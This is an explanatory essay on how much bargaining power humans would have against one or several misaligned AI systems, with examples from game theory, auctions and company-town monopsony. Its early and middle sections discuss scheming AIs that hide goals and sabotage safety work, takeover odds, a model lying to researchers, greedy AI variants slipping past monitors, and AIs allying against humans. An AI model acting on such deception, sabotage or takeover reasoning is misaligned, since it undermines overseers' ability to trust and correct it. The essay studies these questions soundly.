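# Human bargaining power against one AI counterpart and against many competing AI systems

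## What humans would be bargaining over, and with whom

Bargaining between people and AI systems is a topic in AI safety that borrows most of its theory from economics and the study of war. The starting assumption is that developers build AI systems whose goals differ from people's, and that these systems could still gain from something people do or agree to stop doing. Such a system may be too weak to take what it would bargain for, or unsure that an attempt would succeed. A deal can then leave both sides better off than a fight. How good a deal people would get may depend on how many AI systems they face. Several systems might outbid each other for people's cooperation, but a single one might be easier to hold to an agreement.

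The theory applies to a middle range of capability. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers only systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and much stronger ones would lose so little in a conflict that he compares them to humans stepping on anthills. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers a narrower group. A schemer is an AI system that hides unintended goals from its developers and quietly works against them. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future and can expect a more capable successor to replace it, so a modest payment could easily be worth more to it than those prospects.

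People have to offer an AI more for its cooperation as its chance of taking over rises. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives a rough calculation. Suppose people offer an AI half of all future resources, and there is a 50% chance that they keep the promise. The AI halves the value again because it can't check much of the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all resources to the AI, which is more than a 10% chance of taking everything but less than a 15% chance. The numbers are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the AI values the last unit of resources as much as the first.

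Saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that it reliably acts as if it pursued a goal, whether or not it feels anything.

Researchers can test for wants of this kind by making an offer and seeing how the model's behavior changes. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, describes one attempt. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads model welfare work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks openly, to see whether it would then stop lying to them. In one version they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behavior no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. So the model responded to being offered something, though apparently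 not to the money. This was one model in one set-up, and later systems may respond to different things.

### What people have to offer

"Human cooperation" covers whatever people can give or withhold that an AI system values.

Labor is the most obvious thing to bargain over. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and if the staff of a chip factory walk out, the factory stops making processors. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, counts labor, chips and power among the sources of human leverage. He bases this on what AI systems need to run and gives no example of people using the leverage.

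People can also offer legitimacy. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't go to court when someone breaks a contract with it. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose human trustees would hold money earmarked for a particular AI and make contracts on its behalf. An AI that cares about what happens to its earnings would need such trustees. Peter Salib, a law professor interviewed by Transformer, would go further and give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts themselves. People would then have less legitimacy to offer, since the systems would no longer need trustees.

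Information is valuable to an AI system because developers control nearly everything it sees. A message offering payment could be a real offer or another safety test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose, according to Transformer, that AI companies attach a credible "honest" tag to real situations and compensate AIs they have deceived in evaluations. The tag works only if developers never use it falsely, so they would have to give up some tests that depend on deception. AI systems could also offer information. According to *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, most of the benefit to people would come from what the systems could reveal, especially about their own misalignment, and only a minority from their ongoing work.

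Consent is riskier to trade. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI system improve itself and giving up its off-switch. A system with almost any goal has reason to want both, but either concession would leave people facing a stronger party in the next round of talks. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since allowing even a little self-improvement would shift some power to the system.

The last item is an end to resistance. If people and an AI system fight over a pot of resources with even odds, and the fight destroys a fifth of the pot, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of it. An even split without fighting gives each side 0.5, so both should prefer to settle. The two sides are dividing the 0.2 that fighting would destroy, so there is more to divide if people can make resistance more destructive. Goldstein takes this model from the political scientist James Fearon, who also explained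 that wars happen anyway when the sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep the settlement.

In return, Redwood Research hopes that an AI system would stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes it has found, and not try to take over the company that runs it. The AI could bargain for computing power and pay for its work, which are among the examples in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*.

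### The terms, on the sale of a house

Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains bargaining through the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Mohan is her counterpart, the party that decides on the other side of the bargain. Any price in between benefits both of them, so they are bargaining over how to divide the £20,000 difference. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for somewhere to live and Aruna is in no hurry, the price will be close to £69,000.

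The disagreement point is what each side gets if there is no deal. Suppose that without one, Aruna would make £3,000 and Mohan would gain £7,000, so she won't accept less than £53,000 and he won't pay more than £63,000. That leaves £10,000 to divide. If her fallback were worth £8,000 instead, her minimum would be £58,000, and she would be in a stronger position before either of them made an offer.

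A party's bargaining power is its share of the gains that a deal produces over both parties' fallbacks. With the first pair of fallbacks and a price of £60,000, Aruna makes £10,000 on the sale, £7,000 more than her fallback, and Mohan ends up £3,000 ahead of his. She therefore has 70% of the bargaining power, even though the price is halfway between their original limits.

Now a second buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer. This is her outside option, the best deal she could get from someone other than Mohan. It raises her price only if it is higher than what Mohan would have paid without it. In a negotiation with an AI system, the disagreement point is what happens to people if they reach no deal at all, and the outside option is what a rival AI system would give them.

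If Aruna and Mohan fail to agree, she still has her house. By contrast, people who fail to reach a deal with a powerful AI system may lose things they had before it existed, either in a conflict or because the AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni therefore separates the disagreement point from what he calls the no-interaction baseline, which for people is how well off they were before AI. Bargaining only protects people from ending up below the disagreement point, so they could sign a peaceful deal, prefer it to every available alternative, and still be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

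### When many AI systems count as one

If Aruna's two buyers turn out to be a married couple with one bank account, she has one buyer. Whether AI systems are one counterpart or several likewise depends on whether they decide together, and has little to do with how many copies are running. A rough test is whether, when one system makes a poor offer, any of the others would be free to make a better one and have a reason to.

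Goldstein describes several ways AI systems could act as one party: a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, corporation or government of different AIs that have agreed on some structure. A single model could also act as many parties, since a company may run a huge number of conversations with it at once, and a promise made in one may mean nothing in the next. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about it, and thinks the second is probably more practical. If that works, all the copies become one counterpart; otherwise, people may have to bargain with the same model many times over. The post also says a model might scheme in some contexts and merely chase high scores in others, in which case it's unclear that there is any one party to sign with.

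Successive generations of AI models can also be separate counterparts. Redwood Research expects that two misaligned models from different training runs would probably have different goals, so an early model has no guarantee that its successor will look after its interests.

If AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, other humans would be bargaining with the people who control them. Mohseni's model covers this case by putting those people in the AI's place.

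### Rivals, a single partner, or no market at all

Humans could gain bargaining power from facing several AI systems instead of one, because systems that need the same work or the same legal recognition would have to beat each other's offers. Mohseni, who is pessimistic overall, accepts that such competition raises the human share, up to the value of what people contribute. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies a related idea to advice, using the example of a doctor who consults medical models that may favor particular drug companies.

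Rivalry among AI systems may also help people even if the systems don't bid against each other. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* describes a world with one united human bloc and one united AI bloc, each of which values every extra unit of resources equally. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so there is nothing to trade. If the AIs have different goals, each also has to worry about the others winning, and may find a smaller but more reliable share from people attractive. Having more systems also raises the chance that at least one cooperates. With three systems that each have a 20% chance of cooperating, that chance is about 49% if their choices are independent, which may not be true of models that learned from similar data in similar ways.

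Redwood Research adds a kind of rivalry that doesn't require two AI systems to exist at the same time. An early scheming AI can side with people or with a later, stronger AI, so people are bidding for its help. People have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate, while the later AI can't yet promise anything.

The opposite intuition is that people should prefer a single counterpart because they can hold it to its promises. A system that expects to need human cooperation for a long time has reason not to cheat, because cheating once would make every later deal harder. With a dozen systems, people may not be able to tell which one broke its promise, and a deal with one doesn't restrain the other eleven. In Mohseni's model of how that could go wrong, some AI variants leave people a share of resources, others keep everything, and each variant grows in proportion to what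 it keeps. The greedy variants spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share the generous ones give up. If that share is 10%, and monitors catch 15% of greedy variants and confiscate half of what each one has, the expected penalty is 7.5%, and the greedy variants take over.

Competition may damage people's credibility too. Redwood Research lists a tense future with several competing AI developers as one thing that could make AI systems doubt human promises. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that rival systems might also decide they have more to gain from each other than from people. The single-counterpart view has a weakness, though, because a reputation only matters to a party that will need to trade again. A lone AI system that is growing quickly may expect to stop needing people, and until then people have no other system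 to bargain with.

On a third view, the number of AI systems hardly matters, because people will soon have nothing to offer them. Mohseni argues that an AI system that doesn't care about people will never give up more for their cooperation than it would lose without it, and that this limit falls to zero as AI systems learn to do without human work. Competition among AI systems can't raise what people get above that limit. Also, if an AI system needs something that any of several identical human groups could supply, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal.

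The economics writer Noah Smith disagrees that the work will run out. He thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI will be limited and there will be tasks it isn't worth using AI for. But he allows that if energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Mohseni replies that being useful isn't enough, because what people add has to be worth more than the share they need to stay as well off as they were before AI. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for AIs with limited goals and for people who care only about what they consume, but thinks it fails for people who also want to be able to correct the AI.

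## What a second AI bidder is worth to humans

Bargaining theory gives a way to calculate how much a rival AI improves the terms people get. Suppose an AI system produces 60 units of something valuable by itself and 100 with human cooperation, and people have 10 if there is no deal. The AI would give people at most 40 for cooperating, because beyond that it would do better alone. People would accept no less than 10. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 30, and the two sides bargain over how to divide it.

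In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two fully rational bargainers of equal skill would settle where the product of their gains is largest. If people receive h, they gain h − 10 and the AI gains 40 − h. The product (h − 10) × (40 − h) is largest at h = 25, so people end up with 25 and the AI with 75. Each side gets its disagreement point plus half of the surplus.

If a rival AI wants the same cooperation, it will bid up to its own limit of 20, 30 or 40. Economists model the effect on the bargain in two ways. The first is to split the difference. The rival's offer replaces the 10 as people's disagreement point, and they get that offer plus half the gap between it and 40. The second is the outside-option principle, which Aruna's house sale followed. The rival's offer matters only if it beats the 25 that people would have got anyway. If it does, the first AI matches it and offers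 nothing more.

| Most the rival would pay | People get, by the outside-option principle | People get, by splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the second AI is as strong as the first, people get the full 40 under either rule. The rules give different values for weaker rivals. In particular, a rival with a limit of 20 is worth something under one rule and nothing under the other.

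### When a weak offer changes nothing

The case for the outside-option principle comes from modeling the talks move by move. In the standard model, published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each side loses by waiting, and its discount factor δ is the weight it puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A threat counts only if the side making it would want to carry it out.

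Suppose δ is 0.9 for both sides. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side just enough that it won't prefer to wait a round and make its own. If the proposer's share of the surplus is a, the responder must get 0.9 × a, so a = 1 − 0.9a, and a is about 0.53. With a surplus of 30, the proposer gets 15.8 and the responder gets 14.2. People end up with 24.2 if the AI makes the first offer and 25.8 if they do. As the time between offers shrinks, both totals approach 25, which is Nash's answer.

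Suppose people can leave for the rival whenever they have just refused an offer. If the rival pays 20, leaving gains them 10 over having no deal, while staying gains them at least 14.2. The AI can work out that they would never leave, so it has no reason to improve its offer. If the rival pays 30, leaving gains them 20, so the threat to leave is real and the AI has to offer 30. It doesn't have to offer more, because people who can get 30 from either side have no better move.

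Splitting the difference can be right, though. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers model, one in which the bargainers agree because they are impatient and one in which they agree because the talks might break down. Both versions arrive at Nash's split once the pressure to agree becomes very small. The disagreement point is what each side has while the talks drag on in the first version, and what each side has after they break down in the second. So if something outside people's control could end the talks and leave them with the rival's 20, then 20 is their disagreement point and they get 30.

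Most real talks would involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey, gives a formula for combining the two. The disagreement point moves towards the breakdown payoff as breakdown becomes more likely relative to the rate at which the parties discount the future. If the breakdown rate equals the discount rate, the disagreement point is halfway to that payoff, at 15 in this example, and people get 27.5. A weak rival is then worth 2.5 to them. With an AI system, talks could break down because a regulator switches the system off or a developer replaces it with a newer model.

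The conclusion also depends on small details of the procedure. In the version above, nobody can leave without hearing one more offer. The economist Avner Shaked studied markets where people close deals quickly by telephone, so a bargainer can make an offer, hear it refused and hang up. His model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side believes a threat that an offer is final. Fast automated negotiation with AI systems may be closer to Shaked's telephone markets. Binmore and his co-authors also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

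Laboratory evidence for the outside-option principle is mixed. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against the common practice of treating an outside option as the disagreement point, and found that the principle performed well in comparison. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options together with the discount factors, the chance that talks would end and who moved first. Its results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behavior tended to differ where the predictions differed, so the theory is more useful for judging which of two situations is better for people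 than for predicting that they will get exactly 25.

### How strong the rival has to be

Under the outside-option principle, a rival starts to matter when its limit passes 25, the midpoint between people's fallback of 10 and the first AI's limit of 40. Here that means it must value human cooperation at least 62.5% as highly as the first AI does. Below that level, people could face two AI systems and get the same terms as if there were one. Above it, every extra unit the rival would pay goes to people, until an equal rival gives them all 40 and leaves the winner with the 60 it could have produced alone. (The 40 itself shrinks as AI systems learn to manage without people.)

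The result for two equal AIs doesn't depend on a particular sequence of offers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider a seller with one item and two possible buyers, and ask which prices are stable, meaning that the seller and the other buyer couldn't both do better by dealing with each other instead. If the buyers value the item differently, any stable price is at least the lower of their valuations. If they value it equally, the only stable price is that common valuation. In the example, a rival with a limit of 20 guarantees people only 20, which is compatible with both 25 and 30. A rival with a limit of 40 guarantees them 40.

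This assumes that people can deal with both AIs at once. If they have to break off talks with the first AI before starting fresh talks with an equal one, Nash's formula gives them 25 from the second AI too, so leaving gains them nothing. But *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* (Thomas and Wilson, 2002) describes a 1984 model by Shaked and Sutton in which the threat of switching gets a buyer better terms, even though the buyer can talk to only one seller at a time and pays a cost to switch. Still, it's safer for people to have both offers at the same time.

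An outside option can hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. A buyer with a low valuation can signal it by being slow to respond. If the seller can stop the talks and sell on the open market, there is less room for such delay. Buyers with high valuations then no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off. People bargaining with an AI system would often be in this seller's position, since the system knows better than they do how much it needs them.

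### An extra bidder against better bargaining

If people don't know an AI's limit, they could try to become better negotiators or look for another bidder. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that, for a company that is up for sale, an ascending auction among N + 1 bidders, in which the seller must accept the final bid, earns more on average than the best possible negotiation with N bidders. This holds even though the negotiating seller can commit to any selling procedure, including a threat to walk away forever if the buyer refuses her price.

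On the scale of the example, suppose an AI's limit is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 40, and only the AI knows it. Facing one AI, people do best by demanding 25 and refusing anything less. The AI accepts half the time, so on average people gain 7.5 over their fallback of 10. With two such AIs in an auction, the price rises until the one with the lower limit drops out. That limit averages 20, so people gain 10 on average. (Bulow and Klemperer use values between 0 and 1, which makes the two gains 1/4 and 1/3.) With ideal negotiating power, people would gain 12.5 on average from two AIs, but they would gain 15 from a plain auction with three.

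The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their average gain, not about risk, and that each has private information independent of what the others know. It also assumes that they are symmetric, meaning that nobody can tell in advance which of them is likely to value the item most, and "serious", meaning that even the least interested would pay at least what the item is worth to the seller. Finally, it assumes that a bidder with a higher limit also has a higher marginal revenue, which is the extra income a seller expects from lowering her price just enough to include one more type of buyer.

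In the example, an AI whose limit is g above people's fallback has a marginal revenue of 2g − 30. That is zero at a limit of 25, which is why 25 is the best price to demand from a single AI. At a limit of 18 it is −14, because a price low enough to include that AI gives up more on stronger AIs than it brings in. The proof then goes as follows:

1. In any selling procedure where the least interested bidder expects to gain nothing, the seller's average revenue equals the average marginal revenue of the winner, counting zero if nobody wins. For instance, if the losing AI drops out at 28, the winner's limit lies between 28 and 40. Its marginal revenue lies between 6 and 30 and averages 18, which is exactly what people gain over their fallback at that price.
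2. The best negotiation with N bidders sells to the one with the highest marginal revenue if that number is positive, and otherwise doesn't sell. It therefore earns the average of the largest among N marginal revenues and zero.
3. An auction with N + 1 bidders always sells to the bidder with the highest limit, who by assumption also has the highest marginal revenue. It earns the average of the largest among N + 1 marginal revenues.
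4. The only difference is that the auction has the extra bidder's marginal revenue where the negotiation has a zero. Averaged over all the extra bidder's possible limits, this marginal revenue equals the least it could gain the seller, which is zero or more because the bidder is serious. Something that averages zero but varies is worth more than a certain zero if the seller can ignore it whenever another bidder is better.

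If the first AI's limit is above 25, demanding 25 gains people 15, while the auction gains them 13.75 on average. The auction makes up for this when the first AI's limit is below 25, because people who insisted on 25 would get no deal. *Auctions vs. Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1994), an earlier version of the paper, also works through an example in which an item is worth the same to every bidder, but each knows only part of what determines its value. In this example, with two bidders, the power to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer adds 6.25% to the seller's revenue, while a third bidder adds 20%.

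Under these assumptions, a seller gains nothing by negotiating first and keeping the auction in reserve. Bidders would know that an auction follows if the talks fail, so none would agree to a price that makes negotiating worthwhile for the seller. For the same reason, a seller shouldn't accept a high price in return for shutting out other bidders. Paramount did this in 1993, when it agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew QVC was interested. Viacom got options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. QVC sued in Delaware and won, and Bulow and Klemperer think the court was right. The equivalent for people would be to sign an exclusive deal with one AI system for somewhat better terms.

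### Where the theorem breaks down for AI bidders

AI systems are unlikely to be equally strong. If everyone knows that one AI's limit is 40 and the other's is 20, the auction ends at 20, which is 5 less than people would get by bargaining with the stronger AI alone. So a weak rival does people no harm in a negotiation but can leave them worse off in an auction that commits them to accept the final bid.

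A second AI might not be a serious bidder. If it can do without people entirely, it adds nothing to the auction. In Bulow and Klemperer's example with one negotiating partner, the auction is better than negotiating only if the second bidder has at least a 75% chance of being serious.

Similar training probably gives different AIs similar limits, which breaks the independence assumption. This can help people, since the loser's limit is then closer to the winner's and the auction price is higher. Bulow and Klemperer show that an extra bidder still beats the usual selling procedures when bidders' information is related in this way. In theory, a seller who knew exactly how the bidders' information was related could beat the auction with a procedure that took their entire gain, but it's hard to imagine people knowing that much about several AI systems. Similar training becomes a serious problem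 if it leads the systems to bid like a single buyer.

People also have more than one thing to sell. For a seller with K identical items and bidders who each want one, the theorem requires K extra bidders. Adding a second AI system may therefore do little for workers if the two systems can choose among millions of them, unlike when two systems compete for a single signature.

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone can run the auction and enforce the result. Bulow and Klemperer assume a single seller who is interested only in expected revenue. Paramount had a board that could sign for the whole company and a court that could overrule it. No one can sign for humanity, and a group of people who dislike the outcome can make their own arrangement with the losing AI. The bids are also mostly promises. A promise of 40 with an even chance of being kept is worth 20, but it would beat a certain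 30 in the auction. An AI that doesn't intend to keep its promise can bid as high as it likes, so people would need payment in advance, or some other security, before they could compare the bids.

Finally, the human side has all the power in the negotiation the theorem uses for comparison, but in practice the AI would have some too. Larsen and Zhang (2021) make this point about real negotiations in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*. They studied wholesale auctions in the United States, where used-car dealers bid for cars from banks, rental companies and manufacturers. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, the seller and the highest bidder haggle. Larsen and Zhang used 131,443 of these sales to score each side from 0%, where the other side dictates the price, to 100%, where it dictates the price itself. On average, buyers scored 64% and sellers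 62%. The two scores can add up to more than 100% because haggling can produce deals that a dictated price would prevent. When the seller was a car manufacturer, sellers scored over 90% and buyers 4%.

At least part of that gap comes from competition, since far more dealers compete for manufacturers' cars. Manufacturers may differ from other sellers in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly what extra bidders are worth. But it does suggest that competition can change terms substantially even when haggling follows the auction.

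### Playing rivals off one another

Without a binding auction, people would probably take each AI system's offer to the other and ask for a better one, as someone with two job offers might. Thomas and Wilson tested how well this works with 64 students in groups of one buyer and either two or four sellers. The buyer stands in for the humans and the sellers for the AI systems, so a low price is good for the humans. Each seller had a private cost, drawn at random between 0 and 6, and everyone knew that the buyer valued the product at 6. In some rounds each seller submitted one sealed price and the lowest won. In others the buyer collected opening offers and then had four minutes to exchange messages with each seller separately. Buyers could say anything about the competing offers, and the sellers couldn't check.

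With four sellers, auctions and negotiations produced nearly identical prices over the first 12 rounds, 1.87 and 1.88. With two sellers, the average price was 66% higher in the auctions, at 3.10, and 97% higher in the negotiations, at 3.69. Buyers facing two sellers kept an average of 2.90 of their 6 in the auctions and 2.31 in the negotiations. In this experiment, having fewer sellers hurt buyers more when they negotiated than when they held auctions.

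The gap between auctions and negotiations with two sellers was largest when one of them had a very low cost. If the other seller couldn't go any lower, the low-cost seller had no reason to either, unless the buyer invented a better offer from the rival. Some buyers did this. One told a seller who had opened at 5.00 that the rival had come down to 2.25, when the rival had never moved from 7.50, and bought at 2.20. But sellers who suspect a bluff have to worry about undercutting their own offers. Negotiated prices followed the lowest seller's cost rather than the second-lowest, as in a sealed-bid auction, where each seller has to guess the others' offers. Thomas and Wilson expect that if buyers could prove what the rival had offered, prices would fall until the second-cheapest seller dropped out.

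People would have a similar problem with AI systems, which can't easily tell a real offer from a test and have no obvious way to check a rival's bid.

Habits formed in the early rounds also seemed to last. In the two-seller groups that started with negotiation, prices in the next block of auctions averaged 4.01, compared with 3.01 in the groups that started with auctions. Sellers who started with negotiation earned 85% more over the whole session. Thomas and Wilson caution that, with only four groups of each kind, the students who started with negotiation may have been inclined to ask for more anyway.

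## Facing a single employer: company towns and labor monopsony

Workers who have only one possible employer are in much the same position as people who can deal with only one AI system. A market with a single buyer is a monopsony, and economists have looked for monopsony in mining towns, on plantations and among migrant workers. These employers usually set a wage without haggling, and workers accepted it or left.

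### What a single employer pays

Suppose each worker in an isolated town produces $20 worth of goods a day, and every extra 10 cents on the daily wage attracts one more worker. A wage of $10 then attracts 100 workers, and a wage of $20 attracts 200. Competing employers would bid the wage up to $20 and employ all 200. A single employer with 100 workers at $10 would have to pay $10.10 to get one more, and give the other 100 the same raise. The new worker would add $20.10 to the employer's costs and produce $20 worth of goods. So the employer stops at 100 workers and pays them half of what they produce.

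The general formula uses the elasticity of labor supply, ε, which is the percentage by which the workforce grows when the wage rises by 1%. To hire one more worker, an employer paying a wage w has to spend w on that worker and w/ε on raises for everyone else. It keeps hiring until this total, w × (1 + 1/ε), equals the value of what the last worker produces. The wage is therefore ε/(1 + ε) of that value, which is 50% if ε is 1, as in the town, 75% if ε is 3, and 90% if ε is 9.

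The elasticity of labor supply to an employer is high when workers can easily leave, for instance to another mine nearby. A single employer then has to pay nearly as much as competing employers would. The elasticity also tends to be higher over several years than over a few weeks, since people need time to hear about other jobs and move.

Workers who can't leave may still be able to act together. If a union or a government enforces a minimum wage of $15 in the town, the employer can no longer keep the wage down by hiring fewer people. Each worker up to the 150th now costs it exactly $15, so it hires 150, and pay and employment both rise. If the minimum were above $20, it would hire nobody.

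### Coal towns

American coal towns of the early 1900s look like a clear case of monopsony. Many mines were far from any city, so the companies built houses for the miners, hired a doctor and opened a store. Many companies paid in scrip, a private currency that was worthless anywhere else. According to West Virginia University's online exhibition *Economic Control*, this forced miners and their families to buy all their supplies from the company. Companies also hired private guards. Because the house came with the job, a miner who quit or went on strike could lose his home as well as his pay.

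An employer that owns the store where its workers shop can lower their real pay by raising prices instead of cutting wages. If the store charges 25% more than other stores, a $10 wage spent there buys what $8 would buy elsewhere. One independent merchant testified that company-store prices were up to 160% higher than his.

The economic historian Price Fishback doubts that this was typical. In *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (1986), he found that prices at company stores in nonunion areas were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby. Company stores had to compete with other stores for customers, and mines had to compete with each other for workers. Stores at isolated mines sometimes charged more, but higher wages may have made up for it. Miners generally weren't in debt to the store either.

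Company housing may have had a similar explanation. In later work summarized in *Unfettered*, an article in the newsletter Bet On It, Fishback found that rents were similar to or lower than those in many cities. The companies earned about as much on the houses as they would have on other investments. Company ownership also kept outside landlords from taking advantage of the mine's isolation. Companies that treated their miners badly had trouble recruiting, because the miners wrote home about it.

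Other historians disagree. David Corbin argued in 1981 that mine operators exploited the miners of southern West Virginia. According to *Accounting for Coal Miners in West Virginia*, a conference paper that uses one mine's records to compare the two views, Corbin relied on miners' testimony and Fishback on broad economic data. Both could be right, since conditions in the worst towns can be much worse than the average. Fishback also found that conditions depended on how scarce miners were. In *Operations of Unfettered Labor Markets* (1998), a review of American labor markets between 1890 and 1930, he accepts that the market protects workers less as competition among employers declines.

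*Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (Boal, 1995) tests for monopsony more directly, using county records from nonunion West Virginia mines between 1897 and 1932. Boal estimated 1/ε, the gap between what a worker produces and what the worker earns, as a fraction of the wage. A value of 0.1 would mean that miners earned 91% of what they produced. He found that the gap was modest in the short run and very small in the long run, so most miners could probably leave a bad employer eventually, though a family that had just lost its house might not have been able to wait. The test doesn't show that miners were well off, because someone who produces little can earn nearly all of it and still be poor.

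An employer with more power over its workers may also invest differently. Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, studied Illinois coal mines in the late 1800s, when mechanical coal cutters were new. Workers with bargaining power can demand part of the gain from a machine after the company has paid for it, so the company has less reason to buy it. Rubens estimated that a substantial increase in employers' bargaining power (one standard deviation) would have raised the use of coal cutters by 21% but also cut output by 21%, because a powerful employer holds down wages by hiring fewer people. He estimated that the harm from lower output outweighed the savings from the machines.

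### A banana company that built schools

The best historical evidence in favor of a single employer comes from Costa Rica. From 1899 to 1984 the United Fruit Company, an American banana exporter, held a concession covering almost 9% of the country's land. It was the only employer on that land, and it required its workers to live on the plantations.

Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, asked how this affected the people who lived there. The company had chosen land that suited bananas, so comparing the concession with the rest of the country would have been misleading. Instead, the economists used censuses from 1973 to 2011 to compare households within 5 kilometers of one part of the concession's boundary. The government had redrawn that part in 1904 to settle a dispute, following a river with some deviations to avoid splitting existing plots.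 Land on the two sides was alike in elevation, slope and temperature, and almost nobody had lived in the area before the company arrived.

In a 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten counted a household as poor if it lacked at least one of four basic needs: decent housing, sanitation, education and enough income. Across all four censuses, 48% of households were poor, and households on the company's side were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor. The gap was largest in 1973, and 56% of it had closed by 2011, 27 years after the company left. The economists found no effect when they drew false boundaries 2 kilometers to either side of the real one. In the supplement to the published study, they estimated that income per person was 9.6% higher on the company's side.

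The company's heavy spending on schools, hospitals and roads is the most likely cause. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent 23% more per pupil than the government did. Its services were mostly for workers and their families, which would explain why living standards changed so sharply at the boundary. Better-educated migrants don't seem to be the reason, since people who moved to the company's land had less schooling than those who moved elsewhere.

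The company's reports show that it spent the money to keep its workers, who kept leaving to pick coffee, which paid well at harvest time. In 1923 one of its managers estimated that the average laborer stayed in his division for less than two months. The 1925 report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, on the grounds that the company had to "take an interest in our people" if it wanted to keep them. Spending rose, and by 1929 a farm superintendent was reporting that the labor shortages had stopped. The company dominated its territory, but on average it employed less than 5% of Costa Rica's workforce, so its workers could look for jobs elsewhere in the country.

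If coffee was the reason, the parts of the concession closest to good coffee land should have done best. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten found that households there were less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011, long after the company had left, but they call the calculation "heroic" and treat the result as only suggestive.

The economists also built a model of the whole economy to estimate what would have happened under other conditions. In the 2020 version, the company raised Costa Rica's overall welfare by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. In the model, competing employers would have paid higher wages and built less. If schools and hospitals make workers more productive, as the economists assume, the country was better off with the single employer. The households across the boundary lived on government land, so there is no direct evidence of what several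 competing banana companies would have done.

The same company behaved very differently in Colombia, where the armed forces stopped its workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations. Two towns in that region, Santa Marta and Ciénaga, are now among the poorest in the country, although there could be many reasons for that. Costa Rica had stronger democratic institutions, and political parties there had something to gain from protecting banana workers. Its powerful coffee growers needed workers at harvest time, so they had a reason to protect people's freedom to move.

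### Letting workers leave, and stopping them

Governments can decide how many employers a worker can choose from. The United Arab Emirates had many employers, but migrants' visas tied them to one. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, describe a 2011 reform that let any employer renew a migrant's visa when the migrant's contract ended. Before the reform, the new employer needed written permission from the old one.

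The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), reports that migrants already in the country earned more after the reform. More of them changed employers, but firms also kept more of their workers because fewer migrants left the country. The reform seems to have made things worse for migrants who hadn't arrived yet. Firms wanted fewer of them and paid them less, probably because a new recruit was worth less to a firm that could no longer count on keeping him.

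Even a job that ties workers to one employer can be better than what they had before. In *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, the same three economists worked with construction companies to randomize job offers among several thousand people in India who had applied for work in the Emirates. Those who received an offer earned 30% more, though a stronger right to leave would probably have given the migrants a larger share of what they produced.

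In the American South after the Civil War, governments instead restricted competition for workers. Planters who had owned slaves now had to compete for labor. A planter in Louisiana warned his colleagues that by outbidding each other they were putting themselves at the "mercy and power of their agricultural servants". Nearly all the Southern states then made it a crime to entice away a worker under contract to someone else.

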